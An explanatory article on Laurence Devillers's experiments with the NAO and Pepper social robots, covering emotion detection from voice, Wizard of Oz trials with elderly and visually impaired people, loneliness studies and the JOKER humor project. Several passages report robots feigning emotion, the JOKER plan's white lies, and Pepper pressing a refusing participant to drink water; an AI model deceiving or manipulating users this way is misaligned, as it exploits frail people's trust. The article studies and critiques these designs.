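# Laurence Devillers's experiments with social and companion robots

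## Devillers's research question and how her robots detect emotion

Laurence Devillers is a French computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence at Sorbonne University. She works in affective computing, the study and construction of machines that detect, reason about or imitate human emotion, and specializes in emotion in speech. She led a group on the emotional and social side of spoken interaction at LIMSI, a laboratory of the French research agency CNRS that has since merged into a larger one called LISN. The group's material included conversations between people, such as calls to call centers and television interviews. It began working with robots through French projects to develop a household assistant for people losing their independence. The experiments repeatedly use NAO, a small walking humanoid robot, and Pepper, a child-sized one on wheels. From 2019 to 2024 Devillers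 held HUMAAINE, a CNRS chair on spoken interaction between people and machines and its ethics, where her team worked with behavioral economists. She also speaks publicly about AI. *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* (Jourdin, 2026) introduces an interview for the French Senate's television channel in which she warns of the dangers of AI as its development speeds up.

### Empathy for machines that feel nothing

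The robot experiments all concern the idea that machines feel nothing, yet people respond to them with empathy and may grow attached. Devillers (2020) explains in *From traditional man-machine interfaces to empathic machines* why she denies that robots have feelings. She defines empathy as feeling an emotion that fits the one somebody else expresses while keeping the two distinct. The parent of an injured child, for example, feels distress for the child but does not feel the injury. A robot can detect sadness in a voice and answer "I'm sad too," but it has no phenomenal consciousness, meaning no felt experience of anything, and she describes the reply as a kind of deceit. She adds that robots have no guts, hormones or skin, and no desires of their own. Philosophers dispute whether feeling requires a body of this sort. The experiments do not address this question, because they record only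 what people do and say.

She draws on other researchers' work for the claim about people. People felt empathy for a mistreated toy robot, though less than for a mistreated human, and none for inanimate objects. Brain imaging showed similar responses to emotional images of humans and of artificial figures. She thinks a hesitation or a sigh can be enough to make a robot seem alive, and that fragile-looking machines move people more easily.

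Devillers's reasons for building such robots are mostly medical and social. In *Les dimensions affectives et sociales dans les interactions humain-robot*, Devillers (2013) has in mind older people living alone, people with depression or Alzheimer's disease, disabled people and autistic children. A robot might exercise their memory, help with daily tasks or ease their contact with others, and she insists that it would not replace anyone. To do this in conversation, it would have to pick up nonverbal signals. Citing the psychologist Albert Mehrabian, she says these make up more than 80 percent of face-to-face communication. Mehrabian's work is weak support for that figure, because he studied how people convey liking and similar attitudes, which is a small part of conversation. But her argument hardly needs the figure, since a flat "I'm fine" and a cheerful one plainly call for different answers.

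In 2020 Devillers named four risks for much the same users: addiction, isolation, handing over their autonomy to the machine, and confusing machines with people. A frail person may forget that the robot is connected and programmed, and a robot that adapts to its owner could steer the owner's choices. Her most concrete example is an older person who risks their life to rescue a fallen robot, even though the fall cannot hurt it. In 2013 she had already argued against giving robots too much autonomy, and wanted owners, families and carers to be able to change a robot's behavior.

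Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass had already argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people bring the same social expectations to artificial partners as to human ones, and apply social rules to them without noticing. Responding to a robot socially does not require believing that it has feelings or being attached to it. Someone may thank a robot, wait for a turn to speak and laugh at its joke without thinking that it enjoyed the laughter or caring whether they ever meet it again. Attachment shows over time, when a person misses the robot or wants that particular one rather than another of the same model.

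Attachment does not require the belief either. Devillers gives the example of a two-year-old who chats to a teddy bear and turns to it for comfort when anxious, while understanding perfectly well that it is a lifeless toy. Empathy is harder to classify, because wincing at a kicked robot is a response that may or may not come with the belief that the kick hurt. These distinctions matter for interpreting the experiments, because experimenters can record social responses with a microphone within minutes, but they have to ask people about their beliefs and need repeated meetings to observe attachment.

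### From a voice to a label

The team wanted to study how people respond to a robot that reacts to their emotions, so they needed a robot that could detect emotions. *Towards metrics of Evaluation of Pepper robot as a Social Companion*, by Garcia, Béchade and colleagues, describes the system that ran on Pepper. The system's emotion module used paralinguistic cues, meaning what a voice conveys apart from the words.

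The program first cuts the sound into segments of 200 to 1,600 milliseconds. For each segment it measures four kinds of acoustic feature:

- pitch, or fundamental frequency, which is the rate at which the vocal cords vibrate;
- energy, the strength of the sound;
- rhythm, for instance how long the voiced parts last compared with the unvoiced ones;
- spectrum, the way the energy spreads over low and high frequencies, which a listener hears as timbre.

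Such measurements vary from moment to moment within a segment. Devillers, Tahon and colleagues (2014) explain in *Détection des états affectifs lors d'interactions parlées* that a detector therefore summarizes each series with statistics such as its mean or range, so every segment becomes a single list of numbers. They wanted to keep that list short enough for a robot to compute in real time. In their tests on four emotions, the energy in frequency bands modeled on human hearing worked as well as the reference set of features from a 2009 research competition.

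A linear support vector machine then assigns the label. It is trained on segments that people have labeled. Each segment's list of numbers is a point in space, and training finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. For a new segment with features *x*, the machine computes *w · x + b*, where the list of weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned in training. The sign of the result shows which side of the boundary the segment falls on. One boundary separates only two classes, so a detector with four labels (joy, anger, sadness and neutral) has to combine several. A speaking turn can contain many segments, and the most frequent label among them becomes the label for the whole turn.

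Garcia and colleagues report an F-score of 62.4 out of 100 for this detector. The F-score combines precision *P* (of the segments labeled as anger, the share that really are anger) with recall *R* (of the angry segments, the share that the detector finds):

F = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Random guessing among four equally common emotions would score about 25. The 62.4 comes from cross-validation, in which researchers train the detector on one part of a corpus and test it on another. The speakers in that corpus were 20 to 50 years old, and the detector did much worse on the older people who later met Pepper.

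Other studies report far higher scores, some above 90 percent. Devillers and colleagues point out that these scores come from acted speech, and that a system built on it will do very badly with natural speech. They cite a 2003 review in which 87 percent of 104 studies used acted expressions. Outside the studio, people mix feelings, sometimes contradictory ones, which four labels cannot represent.

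This is the technology of the 2010s. Learned features have since largely replaced hand-picked ones like those on Pepper. Speech emotion recognition now usually starts with large neural networks that have learned general features of speech from thousands of hours of unlabeled recordings. Developers then adjust these networks with a much smaller set of recordings, which people still have to label for emotion. Some current models also take in sound directly and process the words and tone together.

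### From labels to behavior

Because a single emotion label is weak evidence about a person, Agnes Delaborde, a doctoral student of Devillers, designed a user profile that changes during the conversation. *Modélisation du profil émotionnel de l'utilisateur dans les interactions parlées Humain-Machine* (Delaborde, 2013) describes the profile for NAO, the robot the team worked on before Pepper. Four of its dimensions describe emotional tendencies: optimism, self-confidence, extraversion and emotionality (how much the person's emotions vary). The other two, affinity and dominance, describe the person's attitude to the robot. The program estimates all six from the emotion labels, the length and number of speaking turns, and scales of valence (how positive or negative an emotion is) and activation (how strongly the speaker expresses it).

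Every dimension starts at a middle value. After each turn, the program computes one score for raising the value and another for lowering it, and raises the value if the first score is higher. The score for raising self-confidence depends on how quickly the person answered, how strong the activation was in this turn and on average so far, whether the person showed anger, how well they are doing if the conversation is a game, and whether the robot is currently being encouraging or empathic. Anger is included because Delaborde treats its spontaneous expression as a possible sign that the speaker is at ease. Each input yields a number between 0 and 1, and the largest becomes the score. Because the rules use averages over the whole conversation, a single outburst matters less the longer the two partners have been talking.

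The profile then determines which behavior the program tends to choose for the robot:

| Robot's behavior | User profile that favors it |
|---|---|
| Directive | Very low self-confidence and dominance; emotional; warm toward the robot |
| Encouraging | Low self-confidence, optimism and dominance |
| Friendly | Self-confident, optimistic, extraverted |
| Empathic | Self-confident, emotional, dominant |
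| Submissive or hesitant | Very self-confident and dominant; extraverted; emotional; cool toward the robot |

The table follows a principle from the psychology of relationships that dominance in one partner invites submission in the other. The robot leads when the user is passive and yields when the user takes charge. Delaborde cautions that these tendencies depend on her setting and sample and do not hold generally.

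The following example, including its numbers, is invented and combines Pepper's detector with Delaborde's rules. At the start of a conversation, a robot asks Mrs. L. whether she would like to go for a short walk. She has five seconds to reply. After four, she says quietly that she probably couldn't manage it. The program divides her answer into four segments and labels three as sadness and one as neutral, so it classes the turn as sad, with negative valence and, because her voice is faint, low activation. Her self-confidence score starts at 0.5. The speed of her answer gives a value of 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 for raising it, activation gives 0.3 and anger gives 0. The highest of these, 0.3, is the score for raising. Her slowness gives 0.8 for lowering, so the program subtracts 0.1, which leaves 0.4. It also lowers her optimism because of the negative valence, and her dominance because she spoke briefly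 and softly. Her profile now fits the encouraging behavior, so the robot suggests going only as far as the front door. If the detector had mistaken the quaver in her voice for anger, the score for raising would have been 1, and the program would have increased her self-confidence score instead.

In practice the profiles varied less than the scheme allows. Delaborde tested the scheme in a storytelling game that 12 children aged 6 to 11 played with NAO, while a person typed in the emotions. Many of the children were shy and answered with short, faint sounds. Their profiles were similar, and the robot behaved in much the same way with all of them. The later program on Pepper also adapted to the balance of positive and negative reactions, which affected, for example, whether the robot kept joking.

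### Hidden operators and human labelers

The person typing in the children's emotions was running a Wizard of Oz trial, an experiment in which a hidden operator controls some or all of a machine that participants may think is automatic. Devillers explains that in the LIMSI versions, the team programs the whole dialogue in advance and the operator enters only what the robot would otherwise have to perceive. This lets researchers collect natural reactions before they have a reliable emotion detector, without detection errors spoiling the conversation. But people who respond warmly to such a robot are responding to a machine that recognizes emotion as well as a human does, and they may respond less warmly to an autonomous robot that misreads them.

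Detectors also learn from human judgments, and listeners do not always agree. In *Impact du Comportement Social d'un Robot sur les Émotions de l'Utilisateur*, Delaborde and Devillers (2012) had two professional labelers annotate recordings made with NAO under an operator's control. The labelers marked out 3,933 segments, each with one emotion at a constant strength. They labeled each segment with an emotion (joy, anger, fear, sadness or neutral) and an activation from −2 (very weak) to 2 (very strong). The researchers counted joy as positive valence and anger, fear and sadness as negative.

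They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that discounts the matches two labelers would reach by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of segments on which the labelers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The labelers' kappa was 0.82 for valence (positive or negative) and 0.57 for activation (strong or weak). If both labelers had used the two options equally often, *p*ₑ would be 0.5, and they would have agreed on 91 percent of the segments for valence and about 79 percent for activation.

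The analysis used only segments on which both listeners agreed, which left 3,756 for valence and 2,313 for activation. The results on how positively people reacted to the robot are therefore more reliable than those on how strongly they reacted. Even perfect agreement would show only that two trained listeners heard the same thing in a voice. Devillers herself divides an emotion into the feeling, the bodily reaction and the outward expression, and notes that people suppress or exaggerate the expression to suit the people they are with.

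## Experiments with visually impaired and elderly people

The recordings that the two professional labelers annotated came from ROMEO, one of the French household-assistant projects. Delaborde and Devillers wanted to know which manner suits a household robot. They invited seven men and seven women with partial or total visual impairment to a model apartment at the Institut de la Vision in Paris, where a hidden operator controlled the robot NAO. The participants' mean age was 58, although the paper's abstract describes them as elderly.

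### Acting out five situations with NAO

Each person spent about 45 minutes acting out five situations: feeling in great shape, being ill, being depressed, having a medical emergency and looking forward to something. They went through the set three times, and NAO's manner changed each time. The researchers expected people to like NAO when it was friendly, empathic or encouraging, and to dislike it when it was directive, neutral or hesitant. NAO's synthetic voice could not yet express emotion and the participants could see little or nothing of its gestures, so its wording had to convey its manner. When NAO was encouraging, for example, it would tell someone they would feel better after lunch and offer to put them in touch with their doctor.

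Nine of the 14 recognized the kind manners as kind, and about ten recognized the unwelcome ones, though they found it harder to distinguish, for example, a directive robot from a mechanical one. Twelve thought that NAO had understood them well, and the other two did not know. The researchers took this as a sign that people believed in the robot and did not suspect an operator. Their answers don't really show this, because someone who had guessed that a person was listening could also have said that NAO understood.

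The researchers averaged the agreed labels from the 3,933 segments to see whether the robot's manner affected people's emotions. Both scales here run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

| Participants' mean score | NAO friendly, empathic or encouraging | NAO directive, neutral or hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, happy scenarios | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Valence, unhappy scenarios | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Activation, happy scenarios | 0.50 | 0.47 |
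| Activation, unhappy scenarios | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Both men and women sounded a little less positive with the unwelcome robot. The acting instructions had a much larger effect. Mean valence differed by about 0.6 between the happy and unhappy scenarios, but by only 0.05 to 0.09 depending on the robot's manner. Delaborde and Devillers call the robot's effect very moderate, and suspect that the artificial setting, with no real task to do, dampened it. They report no significance test. The thousands of segments also came from only 14 people, so they are not independent observations, and one or two irritable participants could account for much of the difference.

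The paper also concludes that the unwelcome manners raised activation in both sexes, but its figures do not support this. Among the men, activation rose from 0.56 to 0.66 in the unhappy scenarios but fell from 0.54 to 0.47 in the happy ones, and the women's averages hardly changed in either. The activation labels were also less reliable than the valence labels, so this conclusion is best disregarded. The remaining finding is a small drop in valence among people who were acting.

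### NAO in two nursing homes

In a follow-up project, ROMEO2, elderly people spoke to NAO as themselves. Yang (2015) describes the sessions in *Détection de marqueurs affectifs et attentionnels de personnes âgées*, a doctoral thesis that Devillers co-supervised. The team recorded 27 residents, 23 of them women, at two nursing homes in Montpellier in November 2013 and January 2014. The residents were between 75 and 98 years old, with a mean age of 85.

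NAO sat on a table and talked with each resident for up to half an hour. It introduced itself and asked about the resident's name and family. Then it prompted them to remember their meals, their medication and what they had done that day. It encouraged them to call a relative, chatted about television, and played about 30 seconds of an old French song for them to identify. The hidden operator followed a tree of prepared dialogue and could type in a few words when a resident said something it didn't cover. Many of NAO's lines were warm, such as "I like your first name." In others, NAO reminded the listener that it was a machine by saying that it had just come out of its box or needed to recharge its battery. The team wanted the residents to see it as an intelligent device, not a human being.

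The residents rated NAO 6.4 out of 7 for politeness, 6.3 for empathy and 5.2 for understanding them. All but four thought of a name for it, such as Pierre, Alfred or Toto. Fourteen said they saw it as a machine, and 13 as a friend or companion. Twenty-two would repeat the test, but only seven would like to own a robot.

The most striking result of the three studies is that nearly half the residents chose "friend or companion" after half an hour, despite the lines about batteries and boxes. It is easy to read too much into this, because the question allowed only two answers and nobody asked the residents whether they thought NAO had feelings. The person who asked the questions at the end had also sat beside them throughout, which made polite answers more likely. More residents wanted another session than wanted a robot, which suggests that they had enjoyed the occasion, with its visitors and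 songs, at least as much as the machine.

The human company mattered. The experimenter beside the resident was there to repeat anything NAO said that the resident had not understood. In the 25 sessions with complete recordings, residents addressed 529 of their 2,410 speaking turns to the experimenter. A 98-year-old woman talked to the experimenter for more than ten minutes and to NAO for 50 seconds.

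Yang also found that residents who saw NAO as a friend or companion were more likely to want a robot (a correlation of 0.63), as were residents who scored low on emotional stability in a very short personality questionnaire (0.64). Yang concludes that the more easily older people project a human image onto the robot, the more satisfied they are. But enjoying the robot could instead make people more willing to call it a friend.

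Some of the correlations may also be due to chance. Age, level of dependence, five personality traits and about ten answers make about 136 possible pairs. If Yang tested them all, about seven would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, and the thesis lists 18. The two correlations above have p-values of 0.0005 and 0.0004, so chance is a less plausible explanation for them than for most of the others. The one about emotional stability deserves a proper test because it bears on Devillers's worry about frail users, since the people most drawn to owning a robot may be those it could most easily unsettle.

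### Pepper without an operator

In both projects, a person listened in the robot's place. Garcia and colleagues tried to do without this help at Broca Hospital in Paris. A laboratory in the hospital's gerontology department runs workshops on digital technology for older people, and the team invited attendees to meet a robot. In the first session, 12 elderly people talked with NAO while an experimenter entered their emotions by hand. In the second, eight people, four of them elderly, met a fully autonomous Pepper once each. In the third, 22 people, 16 of them elderly, met it between one and four times. Because the robot and the participants changed along with the degree of autonomy, the researchers rightly draw no conclusion about the effect of autonomy itself.

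Pepper had four activities. In the emotion game, it asked people to speak with joy, sadness, anger or no emotion. If it detected something else, it told them what it had detected and asked again, up to three times. It also told riddles and ran a quiz on extracts from songs and films. Finally, it tried to persuade people to drink a glass of water, which is a concern in the care of older people. The researchers had told participants to refuse. Depending on the reactions it detected, Pepper made jokes at its own expense, argued reasonably, or tried to calm the person down.

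The paper presents one of these persuasion attempts as an example of success. The participant said that they drank only when thirsty. Pepper said it would joke until they gave in, and offered to show them a headstand. The participant angrily replied that it could do its headstand alone. The program detected the anger, and Pepper told the person to calm down and said it was only suggesting some water. The researchers count this as a success because the reply fitted the emotion and the person became more involved in the conversation. The example does not show whether Pepper can get anyone to drink, and a human carer might hesitate to tell an angry person to calm down.

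In the example of failure, Pepper played "Y'a d'la joie" during the quiz, and the participant said in a low voice that it might be Charles Trenet. Pepper asked for the answer again, and the participant repeated it more hesitantly. Pepper then declared the answer wrong, called the participant a good sport, and said that the singer was Charles Trenet. After that, the participant no longer wanted to talk to it. Pepper had failed to recognize the words, and emotion detection would not have corrected that error.

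Pepper was also poor at detecting emotions in older people. The researchers hand-labeled every segment in which it had detected one. At best it was right one time in two, and at worst one time in eight, half as often as random guessing would be. The participants were between 70 and 85, much older than the speakers in the training corpus, and spoke more slowly. Most correct detections came from segments longer than a second, and the researchers themselves found some of the shorter segments hard to judge.

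Garcia and colleagues nevertheless report that Pepper mostly got the general mood right, positive or negative, because the program summed up the emotions over a whole speaking turn. This is somewhat plausible, since mistaking sadness for anger still gives the right general mood when both are negative. However, they give no figure for it, and the participants thought the robot had trouble detecting their emotions.

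The participants reported more positive feelings than negative ones. They much preferred the emotion game and the quiz, in which Pepper clearly asks for an answer. Those who came back enjoyed the second meeting slightly less than the first. The researchers suggest that the surprise had worn off, but note that the sample is too small for a significant result. In the discussions afterwards, participants worried about the safety of their data.

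The researchers also hoped to find a measure of engagement that a robot could compute for itself. Average speaking time per turn rose and fell with people's own ratings of how involved they felt, with a correlation of 0.866. That looks strong, but the calculation appears to use only four points: the averages for first, second, third and fourth meetings, which rest on 16, 10, 7 and 2 people. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, the probability density of the correlation *r* in a sample of *n* points is proportional to

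(1 − *r*²)^((*n* − 4)/2)

With *n* = 4 the exponent is zero, so every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The two-sided p-value is then 1 − |*r*|, or about 0.13, which means that unrelated quantities would produce a correlation at least this strong about 13% of the time. People who return for a third or fourth meeting are also probably keener, so the averages may reflect who stayed. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the idea needs larger samples.

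### Isolated people and repeated meetings

The dip at Broca raises the question of what happens once a robot is no longer new. Véronique Aubergé, a speech researcher at the Grenoble Informatics Laboratory, thinks this depends on how lonely the person is. In CNRS News' *The Challenges of Social Robotics* (2017), she describes inviting older people to a three-room apartment inside the laboratory, supposedly to test housing for dependent people. They operated the lights, blinds and kettle by giving orders to Emox, a 30-centimeter robot on wheels that researchers controlled from another room. People with reasonable social lives found Emox amusing but soon lost interest. Very isolated people at first did little more than give it orders, but their exchanges with it gradually became intense.

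Emox made small mouth noises and said only a few short phrases. Aubergé hypothesizes that such sounds are enough to create what she calls "socio-affective glue" between a person and a robot. *The EEE corpus* (Aubergé, Sasa and colleagues, 2014) presents an early version of the work as a feasibility study. The robot began in silence, then made noises, then used words, and finally imitated the person's commands. Because the sounds always grew richer over time, their effect is hard to separate from that of getting used to the robot.

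Aubergé hopes that a robot could retrain isolated people for contact with others, but she offers no measurements of their social lives afterwards. She firmly opposes robots whose only purpose is company, which she considers extremely dangerous while so little is known about the bond people form with them. She thinks a robot should have a job that no human could do.

In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a British team, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), measured attachment directly. They analyzed data from 14 residents of two retirement villages, aged 61 to 90, who met Pepper eight times over four weeks. In sessions of five to eight minutes, Pepper taught them about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds while an experimenter cued its lines. Ten residents had four sessions with an emotive Pepper and four with a neutral one, in varying order, and the other four residents met only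 the neutral version. The emotive version raised its pitch, sped up and made larger gestures for happy content, and did the opposite for sad content.

Average attachment scores on a nine-statement questionnaire stayed between low and medium, and did not differ significantly between the two versions of the robot. The researchers had expected attachment to start low and grow, and to be stronger with the emotive version. With so few participants, only a large difference between the versions would have been significant. Two participants already had high scores after the fourth session, and their scores stayed high. In the closing interviews, four people said they would miss Pepper, but two of them had low attachment scores. The questionnaire may have missed their attachment, or they may have only been polite.

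In the interviews, most participants did not find Pepper deceptive, because they regarded it as a machine. Three found it deceptive because it displayed emotions, but thought this acceptable. The two highly attached participants were among these three, which supports the point that people can become attached to a robot without believing it has feelings. In a later thesis covering this and other experiments, *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots*, van Maris (2021) concludes that emotional deception and attachment may have occurred, but with little impact on users.

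### Loneliness and attachment in recent studies

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies of older people using robots, voice assistants or chatbots. Loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations of the change scores in the ten studies with usable data on it (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52), a mild to moderate improvement. Robots seemed to reduce loneliness more than other devices did, but the estimate for robots comes from only four studies and has a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.94.

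These figures compare the same people before and after, without a control group. People who join a study when they feel especially lonely often feel better a few weeks later anyway. No study used assessors who were unaware of the treatment. Large language models have made conversation with machines far more fluent, but only one of the 17 studies used one, and missing data kept that study out of the pooled estimate.

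Murayama and Takase (2025) provide the missing control group in a randomized trial, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*. They recruited lonely people living alone in and around Tokyo. Half received BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, for four weeks, and the other half received nothing. Among the 68 who finished, with a mean age of 82, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group on a scale from 20 to 80 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points. Contact with friends and relatives hardly changed in either group, so there was no sign within four weeks that the robot reduced or deepened people's isolation.

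But human operators wrote BOCCO emo's replies, day and night, and relatives could send messages through it. Murayama and Takase expect the result to carry over to automatic robots. The trial cannot show this, because the comfort may have come from knowing that a person was answering. Results elsewhere are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 people living alone, in which an AI care robot had significant effects on loneliness, and a study of a doll-like robot that found no significant change. It also covers interviews in London and Osaka about a companion robot with a language model. Interviewees saw its potential for company, but they criticised its slow replies and shallow conversation, and worried about privacy and about it replacing human contact.

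The eight studies in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* lasted between 2 and 12 weeks, which is too short to reveal much about attachment. Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026), in *Case report*, followed a much smaller group of five Japanese women, aged 85 to 90, for 18 months. The women had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, and each lived alone with a small talking robot. All five had lower loneliness scores at the end than at the start, but the scores fluctuated, some of the differences were tiny, and family visits and day care changed over the same period. The researchers see no consistent improvement. Four of the women wanted to keep the robot, and the fifth had tired of its repetitive conversation.

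Some participants looked after the robot. One made it a cushion, and another put a cooling pack beside it after it commented on the heat. Her response resembled that of the owner Devillers imagines running to rescue a fallen robot, though she took no risk. When the researchers replaced her robot with an identical-looking one, its count of days since first activation restarted. This confused her, which suggests she had been keeping company with one particular robot.

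Removing a robot can also distress its user, though it is not always clear what that person has lost. *Living with a robot at home* reports on Canadian residents who used a robot for video visits with their families. One resident, who had liked seeing people through the robot, grieved when it was gone: "I have a friend and he left." Another, who had enjoyed the visits just as much, did not mind losing it because there was a telephone next to the bed.

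## The JOKER project on humor and engagement

The riddles and the emotion game that Pepper played at Broca Hospital came from JOKER (JOKe and Empathy of a Robot), a project that ran from 2014 to 2017. CHIST-ERA, a network through which European countries jointly fund research, selected it in a 2012 call. Devillers coordinated it at LIMSI, with partners at Le Mans University, the University of Mons in Belgium, Koç University in Istanbul and Trinity College Dublin. The French funding was 363,440 euros, according to her summary for the French research agency ANR, *JOKe and Empathy of a Robot/ECA*. In it, she promises a robot or on-screen character that can "create and maintain a long term social relationship" through humor, empathy, compassion and charm. The planned behaviors include white lies, although Devillers calls a robot's "I'm sad too" a kind of deceit.

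In *Multimodal Data Collection of Human-Robot Humorous Interactions in the JOKER Project* (2015), Devillers, Rosset and colleagues explain the choice of humor by analogy with human relationships. Joking helps strangers get past their initial awkwardness, gives people who know each other a sense of intimacy, and can defuse a conflict. It might also help a machine recover from its frequent mistakes. But friends may laugh together because they are already close, which weakens the analogy. The researchers also note that joking can shock or offend.

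Devillers wanted some of the jokes, such as those about batteries told in the nursing homes, to remind people that NAO was a machine. In CNRS Le Journal's *Les robots ont-ils le sens de l'humour ?*, she says that humor builds rapport with people. She gives the example of NAO asking them whether they can hear its arms creaking, a joke that only a robot can make.

### Riddles, recipes and teasing

NAO had about 20 riddles. Some were ordinary jokes (the tomato blushed because it saw the salad dressing) and some were absurd (footprints in the butter show that an elephant has been in the fridge). Others were questions about food idioms or who wrote a famous line. The team chose riddles that people were unlikely to solve. After giving the answer, NAO might congratulate the person, tease them by saying that a child could have answered, boast about its chipsets or make fun of its own puny muscles.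 It laughed after its jokes, and after teasing someone, to soften the remark.

In another game, people had to guess NAO's favorite dish by suggesting recipes or asking about ingredients, while NAO made food puns. The program drew on more than 63,000 recipes collected from websites.

In the riddle conversation, the program chose what to say partly from the user profile. It told more riddles and funny stories after positive reactions and ended the conversation quickly after repeated negative ones. This rule could skew the recordings toward people who enjoy the jokes, but it can rarely have cut a conversation very short, since the average length was 2 minutes 26 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 14 seconds.

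### Thirty-seven colleagues in a cafeteria

For the main experiment, the team set up NAO in the LIMSI cafeteria and recorded 37 French-speaking volunteers, all of whom worked at the laboratory. They were aged 21 to 62, with a mean age of 35, and 62 percent were men. Each spent about half an hour with NAO and tried three systems, always in the same order.

| System | How it worked | Activity | Total recorded |
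|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The program reacted to emotion in the voice, not to the words | Riddles | 1 h 30 min |
| Semi-automatic | A person typed in the participant's words and the program answered | Favorite dish | 1 h 25 min |
| Hidden operator | A person chose each of NAO's next lines from over 230 prepared sentences | Both | 3 h 21 min |

The volunteers played the emotion game before the riddles. It took 1 hour 42 minutes in all, bringing the recordings to about eight hours.

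The volunteers filled in a questionnaire after each system. Their median ratings for liking the interaction and for being amused were 4 out of 5 for all three systems. They found NAO friendly despite the teasing, and said they did not feel hurt or embarrassed. The number who agreed that they had wanted to talk to the robot was 22 of 37 for the automatic system, 27 for the semi-automatic one and 25 for the one with the operator.

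Devillers and colleagues describe this as a desire that grew and then leveled off. The change amounts to a handful of people and has several possible explanations. The volunteers may have warmed to NAO, preferred guessing recipes to hearing riddles, or liked a robot that responded to what they said. Because the systems always came in the same order and each had its own activity, the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Colleagues of the researchers may also have given generous ratings.

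The volunteers' expertise also affected the hidden-operator sessions, in which 48 percent realized that a person was directing NAO. Their laughter may have been partly a response to the colleague operating the robot.

### What a laugh can mean

The 2015 paper gives examples of three kinds of laughter, one of which is spontaneous laughter. One volunteer laughed at a line about a sheep that can only count on itself to fall asleep, said "Nice one!" and laughed again. Unexpected compliments such as "You look radiant!" also led to spontaneous laughter.

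NAO asked another volunteer why there are no more mammoths, and the volunteer had no idea. NAO answered that it is because there are no more "papoths" and laughed at its own pun. The volunteer laughed too, thanked NAO for the riddle and laughed again. The researchers think the volunteer first laughed in imitation of NAO and then kept laughing out of politeness.

In the third example, NAO told a volunteer that even its little sister would have succeeded. The volunteer replied that it was a good thing they were not its sister, and laughed. This is mitigating laughter, which softens an unfriendly remark.

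Only the first of these laughs suggests that the person enjoyed the joke, and none shows that the person cared about NAO. The number of laughs is therefore weak evidence of a bond, especially when the robot laughs first and invites people to copy it.

### Labeling engagement

The team wanted a broader measure of engagement, which it defined as the process by which partners start, keep up and end their perceived connection during an interaction. In *Multifaceted Engagement in Social Interaction with a Machine* (2018), Devillers, Rosset and colleagues describe labeling the video and sound on 13 parallel layers. Separate layers recorded head movements, smiles, laughter, breathing, feelings, reactions to the game and reactions to the humor. Another covered backchannels, the small signals a listener gives to show attention, such as a nod or "mm-hm". For laughter, the labelers chose among amusement,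 embarrassment, sarcasm, politeness, relief and failure to understand.

The researchers call engagement multifaceted because it includes both automatic behavior, such as returning a smile, and deliberate thought, such as working out a riddle. Someone who frowns silently over a riddle may be more engaged than someone who chuckles and looks at the clock, but a robot that counted only laughs would rate the second person as more engaged. The paper does not combine these aspects into a score or test them against the volunteers' own ratings.

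It does remark that people's expressions became more frequent the more automatic the system was, perhaps because a freer robot acts more oddly. Dividing the paper's own counts by the recording times gives a different picture:

| Expressions per minute | Automatic riddles | Semi-automatic food game | Hidden operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughs | 1.09 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| Smiles | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
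| Nods | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Eyebrow movements | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

People laughed almost equally often with the automatic riddles (98 laughs in 90 minutes) and the hidden operator (228 in 201 minutes). The remark is based on another measure, the share of the robot's utterances that came with an expression. People laughed during 7.7 percent of NAO's utterances with the automatic riddles and 2.4 percent with the operator. They laughed in the pauses after 2.6 percent of its utterances with the riddles and 4.2 percent with the operator. A plausible reason is that an operator can wait for a laugh to finish, whereas a program may talk over it.

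Volunteers did smile more often during the automatic riddles, 22 times compared with 13 in more than twice the time with the operator. But the emotion game was also fully automatic, and its smile rate was only about half that of the riddles, so the activity may matter more than the automation. The volunteers also met the operator's system last, when a talking robot was no longer a surprise. And with only 13 smiles in over three hours of joking, a couple of cheerful people could have produced most of the difference.

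### How people answer a robot's jokes

In 2016 the LIMSI team published an analysis of humor support, the ways a listener responds to a joke. It covered 49 people who had talked with NAO while a hidden operator controlled it, the 37 from the cafeteria and the 12 elderly people from the first Broca session. NAO made 381 humorous remarks, of which 130 were canned jokes (self-contained jokes with a punchline) and 251 were puns, rhymes and teasing within the conversation.

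The team sorted the spoken replies by type. Some people judged the joke or the robot ("frankly you could have done better"), and others commented on the kind of humor. Some joked back. When NAO told a joke about a robot that went into a café and "splash", one volunteer explained that the robot had taken itself for a sugar lump and melted. In the most common type of reply, at 41 percent, people did not acknowledge the humor. This happened mostly after puns during a cooking game, when people just named the next ingredient.

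People usually acknowledged canned jokes but ignored puns. The team suggests that participants may have ignored weak puns to spare the robot embarrassment. A simpler explanation is that they were trying to win the game. Either way, someone who doesn't respond to a joke hasn't necessarily lost interest in the conversation.

The oldest group judged the jokes more often than the younger ones did, which the team links to older people's preference for polite responses. But nearly all of the oldest group were visitors to a hospital workshop, and the rest were laboratory staff, so the setting could equally explain the difference. Men and women did not differ significantly. People who said they used humor under stress joked back more often, but the p-value was 0.048, and the test treated several replies from the same person as independent.

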